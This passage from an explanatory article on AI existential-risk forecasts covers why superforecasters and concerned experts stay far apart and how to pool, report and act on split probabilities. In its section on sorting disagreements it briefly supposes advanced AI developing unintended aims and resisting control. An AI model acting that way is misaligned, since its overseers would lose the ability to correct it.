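The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned participants put it at 40%. The two groups agree much more closely here, but on a broader set of outcomes, including a 50% fall in population and very low human wellbeing. A constant yearly risk that reached 30% over a thousand years would give 2.7% by 2100, more than 20 times the sceptics' forecast of an existential catastrophe by then. The sceptics must therefore have expected most of the danger to come later,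 or to consist of outcomes short of an existential catastrophe, or both.

### Why the gap survives discussion

Lack of effort does not convincingly explain the collaboration's result. The participants could summarise each other's arguments well, and Karger sees no evidence that a thousand hours would have produced agreement where 50 to 100 had not.

The opponents may instead have started from different assumptions. The sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started with the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived, and asked what would happen to humans once AI was more capable than people. Such differences can survive any amount of shared evidence. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies a person's odds by its likelihood ratio. Suppose A and B agree that some event is ten times as likely when a catastrophe is coming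 as when one isn't. Seeing that event would raise A's probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% and B's from 20% to 71%. B's odds are about 250 times A's both before and after, and that ratio will shrink only if they interpret the evidence differently.

Experts may also disagree about which kinds of evidence to trust. The sceptics gave less weight than the concerned participants to theoretical arguments with many steps, and wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. In the XPT, the two groups agreed about asteroids, where there are records to count, and about global warming, which scientists have modelled in detail. They disagreed about engineered pathogens and AI. Karger describes an expert basing a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replying that this was one person's opinion, not evidence.

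A tendency to expect technology to change the world quickly fits the experts' answers on AI and space better than general pessimism does. XPT participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for pathogens and nuclear weapons, which could reflect a general belief that the world is fragile. But according to Williams, the experts and superforecasters both gave about a 6% chance that world crop production would fall by at least 70% within three years by 2100. The experts expected fewer people to be living under autocracy in 2100 (55%, against the superforecasters' 65.5%), and gave a self-sustaining space colony a 12.5% chance by then, against 3%. On the resolved XPT questions, the experts also expected faster change in both AI and clean energy.

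Selection probably explains part of the gap too. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. These figures come from readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's report, one of whom suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. Other selection effects would have narrowed the gap. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the risks weren't real, and the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part. The collaboration's organisers picked people from opposite ends of the range of opinion, so its 200-fold gap is not an estimate of how much experts in general disagree.

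Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no outcome will soon prove them wrong. This would help explain why four months of discussion changed so little, which is puzzling if participants were carefully weighing clues. As this theory predicts, the people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

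However, people who expect exponential growth would produce the same pattern without any bias, because an exponential curve and a nearly flat one look alike at the start. Those who were most worried also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk, but anyone who assumes that others think as they do will make that kind of mistake. The sceptics barely changed their forecasts either, so we could not use confirmation bias to tell which side was wrong.

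### Later estimates

The groups' forecasts have not converged since the XPT. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the institute asked some participants whether they wanted to change their forecasts, and most did not. In McCaslin and colleagues' survey for their conditional trees, superforecasters still gave far lower probabilities than experts who were worried about AI.

Astral Codex Ten reports that forecasters on the public site Metaculus raised their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 6% to 15% between the summer of 2022 and mid-2023. The site's users choose which questions to answer, so new arrivals may account for some of the rise. The XPT's superforecasters gave a median 0.38% chance of extinction from AI, which rose to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. That is still only a third of the 3% that the AI experts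 gave without assuming any arrival date.

### Turning 0.1% and 20% into one number

A minister may still want a single probability. The arithmetic mean of A's 0.1% and B's 20% is 10.05%. The geometric mean of their odds, which is the square root of the product, is about 0.0158, or a probability of 1.6%.

The arithmetic mean is right if the minister thinks one of the experts has the correct probability and each is equally likely to be that expert. There is then a 50% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 50% chance that it is 20%, which averages to 10.05%. But the mean depends almost entirely on B's forecast. If A lowered her forecast from 0.1% to one in a billion, the mean would only fall to 10.00%.

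When probabilities are small, the geometric mean treats being ten times too high and ten times too low as roughly equal mistakes. If new evidence multiplies both experts' odds by the same factor, it also gives the same result whether the minister pools the forecasts before or after updating them. With a factor of ten, that result is 13.7%. With the arithmetic mean, pooling the updated forecasts gives 36%, while updating the old mean gives 53%. For a minister who began with even odds on the two experts, 53% is the right figure, because the evidence is also a reason to trust B more.

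The geometric mean is very sensitive to careless answers near zero. If A's forecast fell a millionfold, as the public's estimates did when the XPT's organisers asked for odds, the geometric mean would drop from 1.6% to about 1 in 63,000. If A answered zero, the mean would be zero whatever B answered.

The median ignores how extreme the extreme answers are, so one careless person can't distort it. But with two experts it is the same as the arithmetic mean, and in a larger panel it can change greatly when a few members are replaced. If all 89 superforecasters in the XPT had shared A's view and all 80 experts B's, replacing five superforecasters with experts who shared B's view would have raised the median from 0.1% to 20%. The medians for separate causes also don't have to add up to the median for all causes. The superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear weapons and non-human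 causes add up to less than half of their 1% median for all causes. Other causes could explain the difference, but medians can differ in this way even without them.

The table shows how much each of the two means would add to the expected log score, depending on the true risk. Lower values are better.

| True risk | Cost of saying 10.05% | Cost of saying 1.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.100 | 0.012 |
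| 3% | 0.037 | 0.005 |
| 20% | 0.044 | 0.345 |

The geometric mean does better if the true risk is below about 4.6%, and the arithmetic mean does better above that. If A and B are equally likely to be exactly right, the arithmetic mean has the lower average loss (0.072 against 0.178). Choosing between the two means therefore requires a judgment about the risk or about which expert to trust, which the minister hoped to avoid.

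Combining forecasts usually helps in ordinary forecasting, but those results don't show which rule to use for combining forecasts of a catastrophe. The XPT's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical participant's on the questions resolved by 2025. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes how the project won its tournament after combining its volunteers' forecasts and then "extremizing" the result. Extremizing usually means moving the combined forecast away from 50%, on the theory that averaging makes forecasts too cautious when people know different things.

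Extremizing can go badly wrong for rare events. Vera and Ken's average is 5.5% for the hundred hazards that Ken singled out, and 10% of those occur. The average is too close to the overall rate of 1% and needs to move up. But a common way to extremize is to raise the odds to a power, and a power of 1.5 would lower the forecast to 1.4%, further from the 10% that occur.

### Averaging dates and death tolls

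Pooling is riskier still when experts give single best guesses for quantities, such as the number of deaths in a pandemic. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, examined forecasts that researchers had collected over decades in several fields and that could be checked against known answers. The errors had very fat tails, meaning a few guesses were wildly wrong. He showed with simulated data that averages of such guesses may never stabilize, however many experts take part.

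In extreme cases, averaging does not reduce error. The average of 1,000 draws from a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with fat tails, varies just as much as a single draw. With a Lévy distribution, whose upper tail is even fatter, the average of 100 draws is typically 100 times as large as one draw. If experts' errors followed a Lévy distribution, adding experts would make the average worse, because each new expert would add another chance of an enormous error.

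Forecasts about humanity's future vary so widely that one extreme forecast can dominate an average. The XPT superforecasters' median for the number of people still to be born was 500 billion, with a 90% range from 11.7 billion to 100 trillion. If nine forecasters said 500 billion and a tenth said 100 trillion, their average would be more than 10 trillion, about 20 times what nine of the ten believed.

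Cooke recommends asking experts for probability distributions and combining them. Larger and more varied panels then improve the result, and weighting experts by measured performance improves it further. His warning applies if the organiser asks how many people will die, or when. It doesn't apply to averaging A's 0.1% and B's 20%, because a probability for a yes-or-no event is a complete distribution over the two outcomes.

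How the organiser combines the distributions also matters. Suppose a concerned forecaster gives a 90% interval of 2035 to 2065 for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future, and a sceptic gives 2250 to 2650. Averaging the endpoints gives 2142 to 2357, which excludes both groups' medians of 2045 and 2450. Averaging the probabilities for each year keeps both peaks, so a reader can see that almost nobody expects it to happen around 2200.

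### Reporting a split panel

An organiser can usually report the disagreement instead of hiding it in an average. For an invented panel of ten people, the report might read:

We asked five superforecasters and five AI safety researchers to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2100. The superforecasters' estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.5%, and the researchers' from 5% to 40%. After eight weeks of discussion, the superforecasters' median was still 0.1%, and the researchers' had fallen from 25% to 20%. The two groups disagree mainly about whether advanced AI would develop aims that its makers didn't intend. Both support inspections, but only the researchers support a ban.

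The full list of forecasts should accompany the summary, because a confidence interval around the median does not show how much the forecasters disagree. It shows roughly how much the median would vary if the organiser recruited similar people again. For the XPT superforecasters' estimate of total extinction risk, the top of the 95% interval was only about twice the bottom, according to a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's results, but individual forecasts can vary far more than that.

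The reasons are more useful if the organiser sorts them by type. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on podcast debates about AI, separates definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. If two experts disagree about whether an attack by terrorists using a chatbot counts as an AI catastrophe, a clearer question will help. If they disagree about what today's models can do, someone can test the models. A disagreement about whether advanced AI would resist control is causal and may last for decades. Disagreement about how bad it would be for humans to lose power is moral and shouldn't affect the probability.

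The organiser should also collect each person's view before they see the panel's results. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, and lowered it to 20–25% after reading the XPT's results. If another survey combined his new number with the XPT's, it would count the tournament's forecasts twice. He suggests that people could act on the combined view but record their own estimates separately, which would avoid the double counting.

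A single probability can also hide how much evidence there is. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends separately assessing the evidence that a risk will occur and the evidence that it won't, using two measures called belief and plausibility. If an analyst assigns 5% of her total support to "catastrophe" and 60% to "no catastrophe", and leaves 35% uncommitted, her belief in a catastrophe is 5% and its plausibility is 40%, the sum of the 5% and the uncommitted 35%. Someone who assigned 5% to "catastrophe" and 95% to "no catastrophe" would have the same belief but a plausibility of only 5%. Reporting both measures shows how much the analyst doesn't know, but the resulting range is harder to score than a single probability.

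Lastly, the report should show which decisions depend on who is right. Karger considers this the most useful thing to do with the XPT's forecasts. If a policy looks good with both the superforecasters' numbers and the experts', nobody has to choose between them. On a simple calculation, a precaution that costs C and removes a share f of the risk of a loss L is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above C/(fL). Suppose a government values the harm from a catastrophe at $800 trillion, or $1 million for each of 800 million deaths, and is considering four measures.

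| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Worthwhile above | At 0.1% | At 1.6% | At 10.05% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | $20 billion | 10% | 0.025% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Licensing | $2 trillion | 25% | 1% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Temporary pause | $10 trillion | 25% | 5% | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent ban | $60 trillion | 50% | 15% | No | No | No | Yes |

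The government can start inspections without settling the argument, since both experts would support them. Which of the two averages it uses affects only the decision about the pause.

One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration thought that even a large disagreement shouldn't affect policy, writing that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying were both "too damn high". The death of 60% of humanity would be about six times as bad as the loss in the table, so the pause would be worthwhile above a probability of 0.8% and the ban above 2.5%. People who gave 1% and 25% would then disagree only about the ban. A, at 0.1%, would still support only the inspections.
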